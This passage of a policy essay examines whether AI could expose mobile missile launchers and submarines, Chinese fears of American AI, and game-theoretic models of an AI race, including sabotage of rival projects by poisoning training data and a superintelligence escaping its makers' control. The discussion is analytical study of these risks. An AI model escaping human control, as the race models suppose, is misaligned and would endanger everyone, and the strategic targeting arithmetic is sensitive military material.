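Some of the technology has changed since then. In 2018 Geist and Lohn called it "forbiddingly difficult" to recognise targets automatically and combine data from many sensors. They mentioned the computer game StarCraft as a test AI developers were still working on, and a DeepMind program reached the game's top league a year later. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) described major powers as increasingly able to destroy moving targets, and linked this to drones, cloud computing and hypersonic missiles as well as AI. Since 2024 the United States has also launched large numbers of small reconnaissance satellites, which can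 observe the same place more often. But no government has publicly shown that it can track another's mobile launchers continuously.

### How far a launcher can drive

Geist and Lohn also used a RAND model to estimate how many weapons an attacker would need against one mobile launcher. If a Trident missile took ten minutes to arrive, the attacker would need three W88 warheads of 475 kilotons each, or five W76 warheads of 100 kilotons each, even if it knew the launcher's exact location at the moment of firing.

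A simple formula gives the area it could have reached since then:

*area = π × (speed × time)²*

A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres after 10 minutes, and in an area nine times as large, about 1,260 square kilometres, after 30. A weapon that destroys launchers within 3 kilometres of its detonation covers about 28 square kilometres.

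| Minutes since the launcher was seen | Farthest it could be | Area | Fewest weapons, open country | Fewest weapons, one straight road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 km | 6 km² | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.3 km | 35 km² | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 6.7 km | 140 km² | 5 | 3 |
| 30 | 20 km | 1,260 km² | 45 | 7 |
| 60 | 40 km | 5,030 km² | 178 | 14 |

The open-country figures come from dividing one area by the other. Circles must overlap to leave no gaps, so an attacker would actually need eight weapons at 10 minutes and about 60 at 30 minutes. RAND used its own blast radii and allowed for limits in sensing, so its results do not match the table exactly.

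Suppose a country has 100 launchers in the field, all able to leave the road. An attacker whose information is 10 minutes old needs at least 500 warheads. If the information is 30 minutes old, the attacker needs at least 4,500, more than twice the roughly 1,800 the United States has deployed.

An attacker can also save time by moving its weapons closer. In the RAND model, one or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby were enough to destroy each launcher, and with a flight time of only a few minutes, even conventional weapons might work. Geist and Lohn thought conventional weapons were especially dangerous because a threat to use them is easier to believe. But a rival would easily notice forces that close to its launchers, and might conclude that it had to fire its missiles before losing them. The attacker would also be under pressure to act quickly, because its opportunity would last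 only minutes. Geist and Lohn suggested that states could make a verified agreement to keep such weapons a certain distance away.

### What AI would speed up

Before an attacker can fire at a launcher, a sensor has to pass over it, somebody has to recognise it in the data, and planners have to assign a weapon. AI could greatly shorten the last two steps.

Suppose satellites photograph a mobile launcher's region every 20 minutes and a missile takes 10 minutes to get there. If analysts and planners need an hour, the launcher's position will be 70 to 90 minutes old when the missile lands, depending on when the last satellite passed. By then the launcher could be anywhere in an area of 6,800 to 11,300 square kilometres. If a program did the same work in one minute, the area would shrink to between 170 and 1,340 square kilometres.

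That is an enormous improvement, but making the program even faster would add almost nothing. If it took no time at all, the area would still be between 140 and 1,260 square kilometres. The rest of the delay comes from the gaps between satellite passes and the missile's flight time, which better software cannot shorten. More satellites can close the gaps, as long as the launcher isn't in a tunnel or under cover when they pass.

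An attacker could allow for the launcher's movement during the missile's flight by sending the missile an updated position. If the last update came two minutes before impact, the launcher could have driven only 1.3 kilometres and one weapon would be enough. The attacker would have to see the launcher at that moment, get a message through to the missile, and have a warhead that could steer to the new position. Geist and Lohn thought the steering would require extremely sophisticated guidance.

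AI could also be used for sensor fusion, the combining of data from different sensors. A radar satellite can image vehicles through cloud but may not distinguish a launcher from a fuel tanker. An intercepted radio message may identify the unit but give only a rough position. A program that matches the two could identify the launcher. It could also learn the crews' habits and predict where they will go next, work that took American analysts years during the Cold War.

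#### False alarms and survivors

Because launchers are rare, even a low error rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose a program examines a million large vehicles, 100 of which are launchers. If it finds 95 of the launchers and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other vehicles, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one in ten flagged vehicles will be a launcher. A second sensor could remove most of the false alarms, but the launchers keep moving while the flagged vehicles are checked.

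The attacker also has to find nearly all of the launchers. If it has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, about five will survive on average, and the chance of destroying all of them is 0.6%. To have an even chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.3% chance against each. These figures assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently, but a single trick that fools the sensors might save many launchers at once.

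#### Programs that help the hider

War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019) suggests that AI may be best at deception. It describes hypothetical "fog of war machines", programs that plan deception automatically and fill a rival's sensors with data that neither people nor AI can interpret. Software that detects fakes would probably help the rival little, because it has to be trained on real examples, and a state hiding its forces would let the rival see as few of those as possible. That state could also make its genuine radio traffic look fake.

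Geist and Lohn describe simpler methods. An attacker can make a program misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice, and does not need access to the program. A state could also mislead a rival's program while it is learning. If the state's launchers followed one set of routes for years in peacetime, the program would learn to look there, and the crews could go somewhere else in a war.

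In January 2026, Geist and six other RAND researchers returned to the subject in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), which includes hiding versus finding as one of the four. They call their assessment preliminary, but they advise the American military to look for ways to use AI for deception, which suggests that they do not expect the finders simply to win.

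One weakness in the sceptics' case is that researchers have produced many of their most striking deceptions by altering digital pictures. A real launcher's disguise has to work against cameras and radars from several angles and in all weather, and its crew cannot test it against secret American software. A state with excellent decoys may therefore still be afraid, because it cannot find out how good they are.

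### Submarines

At sea, the hider starts with a larger advantage. A missile submarine moving quietly at 5 knots, or about 9 kilometres an hour, is much slower than a launcher on a road, but a searcher that loses it may not hear it again for days. After one hour, the submarine could be anywhere in an area of about 270 square kilometres. After a day, that area grows to about 155,000 square kilometres, which is larger than England.

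The search for submarines depends mostly on sound, because light and radio waves do not travel far in seawater. Suppose an underwater microphone can detect a submarine from 10 kilometres away. Covering the area the submarine could reach in a day would take about 500 microphones. Covering a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres, roughly the size of Europe, would take 32,000.

AI could help a listening station detect fainter submarines amid the noise of waves, ships and whales. Sound that spreads freely in all directions loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A program that could recognise a signal 6 decibels weaker would double the detection range, so a searcher would need only a quarter as many microphones, or 8,000 for the large area. A new class of submarine 6 decibels quieter would cancel the gain.

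That may be why Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, calls the advance evolutionary. He examined quantum sensors, sensors in space, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, can improve detection. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

Others expect the searchers to do better. According to Asia Times, the British engineer David Stupples forecasts that continuous learning will let programs predict what submarines will do, and that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, much as the skies did with radar. An Australian study reprinted by Radschool, an air force association's website, expects broadly transparent oceans by the 2050s. According to the study, Western submarines became orders of magnitude quieter during the Cold War,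 but future improvements in hiding will probably matter less.

The disagreement is partly about whether past progress in quieting will continue. Two orders of magnitude in sound energy are 20 decibels, several times the improvement in the example above. If submarines are now nearly as quiet as engineers can make them, even modest improvements in listening will add up. Stupples and the Australian authors also forecast the combined effect of many sensors, which may be larger than that of any one sensor.

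According to Asia Times, some Chinese articles describe a system that would cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, respond that this would require several layers of connected sensors and presumably a great deal of data on how each target submarine sounds. They also note that the articles may have had state approval. If so, the articles may have been meant to worry the US Navy, which has spent decades looking for ways its own submarines might be found.

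A rival may also suspect the purpose of a search. Stefanick (2025) distinguishes tactical anti-submarine warfare, which protects ships and land targets from attack submarines, from strategic anti-submarine warfare, which hunts the submarines that carry a rival's nuclear missiles. Navies develop most of their anti-submarine equipment for the tactical task. But the same microphones and aircraft can be used for both, so when a navy buys better sonar to protect its aircraft carriers, its rival has reason to fear for its own second-strike force.

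### Chinese writing on American AI

Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that Russia and China both seemed to believe the United States was trying to use AI against their retaliatory forces. They also saw how an American programme meant to track a minor nuclear power's mobile launchers could feed this belief, since the same technology might one day work against Russian and Chinese launchers.

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a report that Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng wrote at Tsinghua University in August 2018. Chen and Zhu said that AI could cause trouble by making retaliation less credible, even without destroying a country's ability to retaliate. They reported that American work on tracking mobile launchers had increased concern in China and Russia. They expected leaders to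 come under more pressure to strike first, and warned that countries might respond with more dangerous weapons or with AI systems that were not yet safe.

Chen and Zhu suggested that a threatened state could attack its rival's sensors or deceive the rival with generative adversarial networks or other methods. They said these measures could themselves worsen the security dilemma. But they thought a country could strengthen its silos, and that better reconnaissance might give leaders who distrust each other more reliable information. A scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and arms control agreements easier to check.

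The resemblance to the RAND workshops is close and extends even to the generative adversarial networks. Saalman says that such Chinese analyses draw on Western writing and on Western, particularly American, technological advances. This limits what they can prove about American capabilities. If American analysts warn that AI may expose mobile launchers, Chinese analysts cite the warning, and Americans then quote the Chinese work as evidence of alarm in Beijing, all three publications may rest on a single guess. The alarm could still be sincere, since people often learn what to fear from their rival's experts.

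China's armed forces also plan to use AI, including the same tools they might fear in American hands. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 publications linked to the Chinese armed forces. They found that the armed forces intend to use AI to strengthen their "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to destroying it. They also found that many decision-makers were starting to recognise that AI could create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

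#### The 90-second estimate

Fear is more prominent in a New York Times review published on 23 November 2026, for which Chris Buckley examined more than 100 recent Chinese studies and spoke to experts and former American officials. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Buckley's main finding, that Chinese military researchers worry AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing thinks AI is making it much harder for its missiles to survive.

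Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut the American nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* rightly presents this as a scenario, because the researchers were hypothesizing about what might become possible, and the United States is not known to have such a system.

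A Chinese planner would care about a faster US decision because it would give a mobile launcher less time to move. Suppose a missile takes 10 minutes to arrive, and the attacker last saw the launcher when the decision process began. If the decision takes 15 minutes, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 870 square kilometres when the missile arrives, compared with about 185 if the decision takes 90 seconds. But a government planning a surprise attack could decide days earlier and wait for good information before firing. A faster decision would help it most in a crisis that neither side had planned, when the lack of time would also be dangerous for the United States.

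Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, told the newspaper that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information on which such a decision depends. Two Chinese military institutes seem to share that concern. In a 2026 study, they warned that AI could amplify false data and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command.

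La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that the review documents fears and forecasts. It does not show that AI can already find China's missiles, and it contains no official statement from Beijing. Researchers at a military academy may influence the leadership, but they may also write about American AI to get funding for their own.

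Sceptical studies such as Sanchez's probably do little to calm Chinese planners. Outside experts have to rely on public information, and the planners cannot inspect the secret programs that matter most. If Long and Green are right, outsiders underestimated American tracking throughout the Cold War, so planners who know that history have some reason to discount outsiders' reassurances now.

### Does this fear explain China's build-up?

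The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, estimates that China has about 620 warheads. China has also built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it test-fired a long-range missile from a submarine. The United States has a total military stockpile of about 3,700 warheads, and Russia has about 4,400.

American officials underestimated how fast China's nuclear stockpile would grow. In 2020 the Pentagon put it in the low 200s and expected it to at least double over the next decade. In 2022 the Pentagon said China already had more than 400 warheads. It now expects China to have about 1,000 by 2030.

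Recent AI cannot have started the expansion. Construction of the silos was under way by early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared, and the decision to build them must have come earlier. The Tsinghua report shows that fear of AI dates back to at least 2018, but a university paper is weak evidence that the leadership was basing its plans on that fear.

Satellites can easily find silos, so building them makes more sense as a response to better reconnaissance if China no longer trusts concealment. An attacker assigning two warheads to each silo would need 640 warheads to target 320 silos, more than a third of those the United States has deployed. It might need that many even if many of the silos were empty. Russia went through a similar change when it began to doubt that its mobile missiles could stay hidden. But planners could have lost faith in concealment because of ordinary satellites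 and radio interception, without considering AI.

#### Missile defence and conventional strike

Missile defence is an older explanation for China's expansion and fits the numbers well. If a country had 100 warheads that could reach the United States and a first strike destroyed 90 of them, the United States would need 40 of its 44 interceptors to fire four at each remaining warhead. If the country had 1,000 warheads, a strike that destroyed the same share would leave 100, and the United States would need 400 interceptors. Golden Dome will give China a further reason to expand if the United States builds it, but it was proposed too late to explain the silos.

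The two fears are hard to separate because each makes the other worse. If better tracking let the attacker destroy 99% of the warheads, a force of 100 would have one left, and even a poor defence might stop it. Saalman quotes a Chinese government white paper of November 2025 that lists early warning, the ability to get missiles past defences, rapid response and survivability among the needs of the country's nuclear forces. China would want all of these against a first strike followed by missile defence, whether or not the attacker used AI.

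American conventional weapons are another likely influence. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. If the United States attacked China's launchers with conventional missiles, keeping that promise could mean China lost much of its deterrent. More silos and warheads would make such an attack harder to complete, but Geist and Lohn warn that AI might also make conventional weapons precise enough to destroy hardened silos.

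#### Ambition

Ambition could lead China to expand its nuclear arsenal even without an American threat. Wang and colleagues describe the Chinese armed forces' most ambitious long-term goal as matching or exceeding American military capabilities by mid-century. A country with that goal might want a nuclear arsenal to match, if only for status or to discourage the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan. In testimony to a congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) said that China was expanding its undersea forces to undermine American superiority beneath the sea.

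His reading explains attack submarines better than submarines that carry nuclear missiles, which a frightened state would also want. The size of the arsenal is also ambiguous. A force of 1,000 warheads would still be much smaller than the American one, and a government that wanted only to be sure it could retaliate might build that many. If China kept building after it had enough to retaliate following any plausible attack, ambition would become the better explanation. But Chinese and American planners would probably disagree about when China had reached that point, especially if they held different views of what AI can find.

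On present evidence, missile defence, conventional strike and ambition explain the start of China's build-up better than AI does, but AI may matter more to what China does next. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's account of the review, fear of American AI could make Beijing less willing to accept limits on its arsenal. A government that expects to lose a larger share of its missiles in a first strike would want more of them, and it would have to set the size of its arsenal years before it knew how well the American programs worked.

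China is worried partly about who will have the better AI. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, told The New York Times that the American lead in advanced chips adds to Beijing's anxiety. On 18 November 2026, five days before the review appeared, a report to Congress said the Chinese military was trying to obtain the most advanced chips made by the American company Nvidia.

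## Fear that a rival will reach advanced AI first

Chinese researchers fear what American AI might do to China's missiles. Some American officials fear more broadly that China could be the first to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and that China could then dominate every other country. The closest precedent is the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb before Germany did.

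### The race against a German bomb

Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, hinting that Germany might be working on a bomb. The evidence was slight. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments on uranium.

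The American atomic bomb programme stayed small until British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The US Army took charge in the summer of 1942, within weeks of Germany's decision against a crash programme. American leaders did not know about that decision. By early 1944 British intelligence judged that Germany had no large bomb programme, but Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, wanted stronger proof.

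The Alsos mission, a group of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies across Europe in search of German laboratories. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not close to one. In April 1945 the mission found the last German experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch, where it had never sustained a chain reaction.

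The American project went on. Most of its workers did not know what they were making, let alone what Alsos had found. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, heard in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and left that December. Historians know of no other scientist who left for that reason. The United States tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered and dropped two on Japan in August 1945.

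If fear of Germany had been the only cause, the project should have stopped when the fear proved groundless, unless stopping would have saved little. By November 1944, the United States had already built most of the huge plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and it was still at war with Japan. Some officials had also long had other adversaries in mind. In May 1943, the committee overseeing the project discussed using the first bomb against the Japanese fleet. Four decades later, Rotblat recalled Groves saying at a dinner party in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, though nobody else has confirmed the remark.

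Fear of a German bomb therefore explains why the scientists pressed for the project and why it began so urgently, but explains much less about how it ended. The case also shows how hard it can be to get reassuring evidence in time. Goudsmit could read Weizsäcker's papers only because an Allied army had captured the city.

### Why AI invites the same fear

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most intellectual work at least as well as the most capable people, and superintelligence would do it far better. Both are perceived future capabilities. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it has already arrived.

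Nobody knows how much AGI would help a country in a war, either. Those who fear AGI most expect it to provide a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world. They often expect this to come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. Rivals might soon be unable to catch up with a country that was a few months ahead when this began.

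*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists capabilities that a superintelligence might invent, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure, a missile defence good enough to stop all retaliation, and a way to find hidden submarines and launchers. No test available today could settle whether AI would quickly bring military dominance. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such weapons even if a superintelligence designed them. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies affected armed forces, also doubt that dominance would come quickly.

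Secrecy adds to the uncertainty, because a company can use its strongest system for months before releasing it, or never release it. As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is also much harder to count than aircraft or missiles. A satellite photograph can show a data centre, but not how capable the software inside is.

### Measuring the American lead

Researchers usually measure the lead by counting the months between an American model reaching a certain score on a set of tests and a Chinese model matching it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

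This figure covers only models that outsiders can test. If American companies held back their best systems for five months and Chinese companies held back theirs for two, a public gap of seven months would mean a real gap of ten. The real gap could just as easily be smaller than the public one.

Test scores can also make a follower look more independent than it is. A follower can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and may then match the leader's scores without being able to overtake it. Stealing the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could close the gap more completely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that no leading AI company can yet stop a determined government from stealing its weights.

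A lead on tests does not guarantee a military lead, because armed forces also need drones, sensors and people who know how to use the software. A seven-month lead might mean little if progress were slow, but an intelligence explosion could produce several generations of systems in that time.

### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out four assumptions behind the case for it:

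- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while others lack it will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- A country's safety depends on who gains that advantage.
- A rival is racing already, or probably will.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the case in June 2024. He argued that China was still a serious competitor and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He also thought a large lead would make AI safer, because the United States could use some of it to slow down at the critical moment and work on keeping its systems under control. A country with no lead would fall behind if it paused. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

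Supporters of racing have other reasons to doubt that slowing down would make AI safer. Safety researchers learn more from advanced systems than from weak ones, and advanced systems may be able to do some of the research themselves. If so, slower development would also slow safety research. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb years before American intelligence expected it to, which gives some support to the fear of falling behind. A government that waited for proof that China was ahead might get it too late.

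*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of how a state could decide to race despite knowing the danger. In it, American leaders see a 10% chance that a superintelligence they built would escape control and threaten human survival. If they don't build one, they see a 20% chance that China will, an outcome they consider just as bad, so by their estimates building one halves the risk.

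This applies the hedging rule to AI and, like the simple version of that rule, leaves out the rival's response. If building also carried a separate 10% chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk would be about 19%, almost the same as the risk of holding back.

### Would racing make a state safer?

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumption that advanced AI would give a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes racing very dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the US project before it was finished. The rival might hold back if it didn't understand the stakes, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to hurry. It might also hold back if the project stayed secret, but a project using so much electricity and so many chips would be hard to hide. Finally, it might hold back if it expected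 to win the race itself, but then it would have to be close behind, leaving the United States no time to spare for safety.

If China could steal the results by spying, the American project would speed up China's, much as the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union. Security good enough to prevent the theft would give China more reason to attack.

An AI able to defeat the armed forces of a great power would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it against their own country's institutions. Rendall and colleagues raise a similar objection to Aschenbrenner's plan. They add that it assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse American terms afterwards, and that the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety.

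Supporters and opponents of racing disagree about which game the two countries are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to, and races only out of distrust. The table gives the value of each outcome under three sets of assumptions. Values can be compared only within a column.

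| Outcome | Case for racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 10 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a race between two countries because haste makes accidents, war and misuse more likely. If racing doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaced it. They also assign a lower value to racing when the rival does not, because a small lead may not bring dominance. A country might need to be fifteen steps ahead of its rival rather than one, and theft or sabotage could stop it from getting that far ahead.

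Taken literally, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers still favour racing. A state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it gains 1 if the rival races, so even a slight doubt that the rival will hold back would make racing the better choice. Their case for restraint depends on a further claim, that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. If racing made the rival certain to race too, restraint would be the better choice as long as it gave the rival more than a one-in-three chance of holding back. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, a situation they consider unrealistic.

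Under Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead, the threshold would be 50%. Baliga and Sjöström showed that a trust dilemma can also end in a race, even when nearly all states prefer peace.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues think that neither superpower would let the other win a race to superintelligence. A rival that built a superintelligence could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either possibility would give other states reason to stop the project. If each superpower expects the other to sabotage any attempt at dominance, neither should try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

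A state would start by spying on a rival's AI project. It could then bribe or blackmail insiders, corrupt the training data or make the chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly attack the software that runs the cooling and power systems, and as a last resort it could fire missiles at the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think the rival could do little to prevent this. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach it.

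"Superintelligence Strategy" opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because satellites would easily see a large compound in the desert, and China would have no reason to wait until it was finished. The paper notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which would be hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival's system is ready, based on an estimate of what the system will be able to do. In that respect, MAIM is closer to preventive war against a suspected weapons programme. An estimate as wrong as those of the missile gap could lead a state to attack a project that posed no danger.

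Hendrycks and colleagues observe that large training runs are unpredictable and sometimes fail on their own, which would help disguise sabotage. But a government could also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage and retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues want the two sides to agree in advance on what each step of escalation means. They also want states to promise not to fortify their data centres, because even rumours of fortification could cause alarm.

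Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage could hold AI back permanently. Better algorithms and chips may eventually let developers build advanced systems without huge data centres, so saboteurs would have no obvious target. AI may also help defenders repair weaknesses in their software, leaving missiles as a rival's only means of sabotage. Rendall and colleagues question whether a government would risk war with a nuclear power over a technology that many leaders still regard as science fiction. They think a government might take that risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way.

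Sabotage could deter a race only if leaders took superintelligence seriously enough to make the threat believable, but leaders who did would also be quicker to attack on weak evidence.

### A disaster that both sides would share

One might expect a large enough danger to stop a race by itself. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not if both sides would suffer equally. In his model, two states are close to finishing an AGI, and each can deploy it or wait. If the winner takes everything, their payoffs are:

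*deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*wait while the rival deploys: −(1 − π)D*

- *π* is the chance that the system is safe.
- *V* is the value of winning.
- *D* is each state's loss if the system causes a catastrophe.
- *I* is the cost of building and deploying the system.

The possible catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying is better than waiting whenever *V* exceeds *I/π*, however large *D* is.

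Suppose an AI system costs 10 and has an 80% chance of being safe, but would otherwise cause a catastrophe with a loss of 100 to each state. If winning is worth 30 when the system is safe, a state that deploys it can expect to lose 6. If the state waits and its rival deploys, it can expect to lose 20. Both therefore hurry to deploy a system that leaves even the winner worse off on average. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", and it grows as the possible catastrophe gets larger.

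The result depends on assuming that the rival will certainly deploy if the state waits. If there is some chance that nobody deploys, and both then lose nothing, the size of the catastrophe matters again:

| Loss from a catastrophe | Deploying beats waiting if the prize exceeds | Deploying is worth its risk if the prize exceeds | With a prize of 30, waiting is better if the chance that nobody deploys exceeds |
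|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 7% |

Tan acknowledges that his model describes a race already under way. He contrasts it with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, who modelled the earlier choice of whether to race. They found that restraint can be stable when the expected harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of being first. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the race has started.

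Tan's model also covers a state that fears its rival is careless. If a state thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, deploying first seems to lower the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points. With *D* at 100, that reduction is worth 10, the whole cost of building and deploying the system. The state would then deploy for any prize, however small. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of several American AI companies. If each side believes it is the more careful one, at least one is wrong, but both will hurry to deploy.

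Some Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have been a disaster for both sides. The physicist Arthur Compton later said that he would rather have accepted Nazi rule than risk ending human life, and that he had set the limit for this risk at about three chances in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues place the discussion of this risk after Germany's defeat, but Compton dated it to the summer of 1942, when the scientists still feared a German bomb.

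If Arthur Compton remembered correctly, he was prepared to lose the race for the atomic bomb if the risk of igniting the atmosphere exceeded a set limit. Nobody had to stop because of that limit. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, said afterwards that such an explosion was impossible and that nobody had gambled on the odds. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of catastrophe of more than 10%.

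### When knowing more is dangerous

Satellite photographs of Soviet missile sites eased American fears in 1961. But *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that better information about a rival's AI could make a disaster more likely.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a level of ability between 0 and *μ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest score wins:

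*score = ability − safety*

If the winner chose a safety level of 0.9, there is a 10% chance of disaster. When *μ* is high, ability matters more and a team gains less by cutting safety. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and *μ* is 2. If neither knows its own ability or its rival's, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises that chance by about 5 percentage points, too little to justify the extra risk, so both choose complete safety.

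If both teams' levels of ability are public, the better team knows exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it has to cut safety to 0.2 to stop its rival from overtaking it, and the chance of disaster is 80%. At the same enmity, a team with a lead of 1 or more can be completely safe.

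The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the levels of ability they might have:

| Enmity | *μ* | Neither team knows any abilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know no team's ability, including their own. Knowing every team's ability can be the most dangerous condition, but when enmity is low and ability matters less, it is safer than each team knowing only its own. Lower enmity never makes the teams less safe, whatever they know.

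The 1961 photographs are consistent with the 2013 model, because they revealed that the United States was far ahead, and a team with a long lead can be more careful. American and Chinese leaders might not be reassured if they learned exactly how close their AI programmes were. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* presents a later model in which states that discover a wide gap compete less, while those that discover a narrow one have more reason to take risks. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning, and in the 2013 model even the smallest lead wins outright.

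Falling behind can also discourage recklessness. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up, provided its rivals are only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable.

These results do not justify secrecy. In the 2013 model, the teams cannot negotiate, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that hiding information can make it harder to build trust. The teams are also racing from the start, so the model does not cover information that a rival had never entered the race, like the information Alsos found.

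### What officials have said and done

American officials have repeatedly named competition with China or other adversaries as a reason for regulating AI less. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose title includes "Winning the Race", called victory by the United States and its allies imperative. That December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, arguing that the country was in a race with its adversaries and that its companies needed freedom from burdensome rules to win. In September 2026, while some AI executives were calling for a slower pace, he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Rendall and colleagues.

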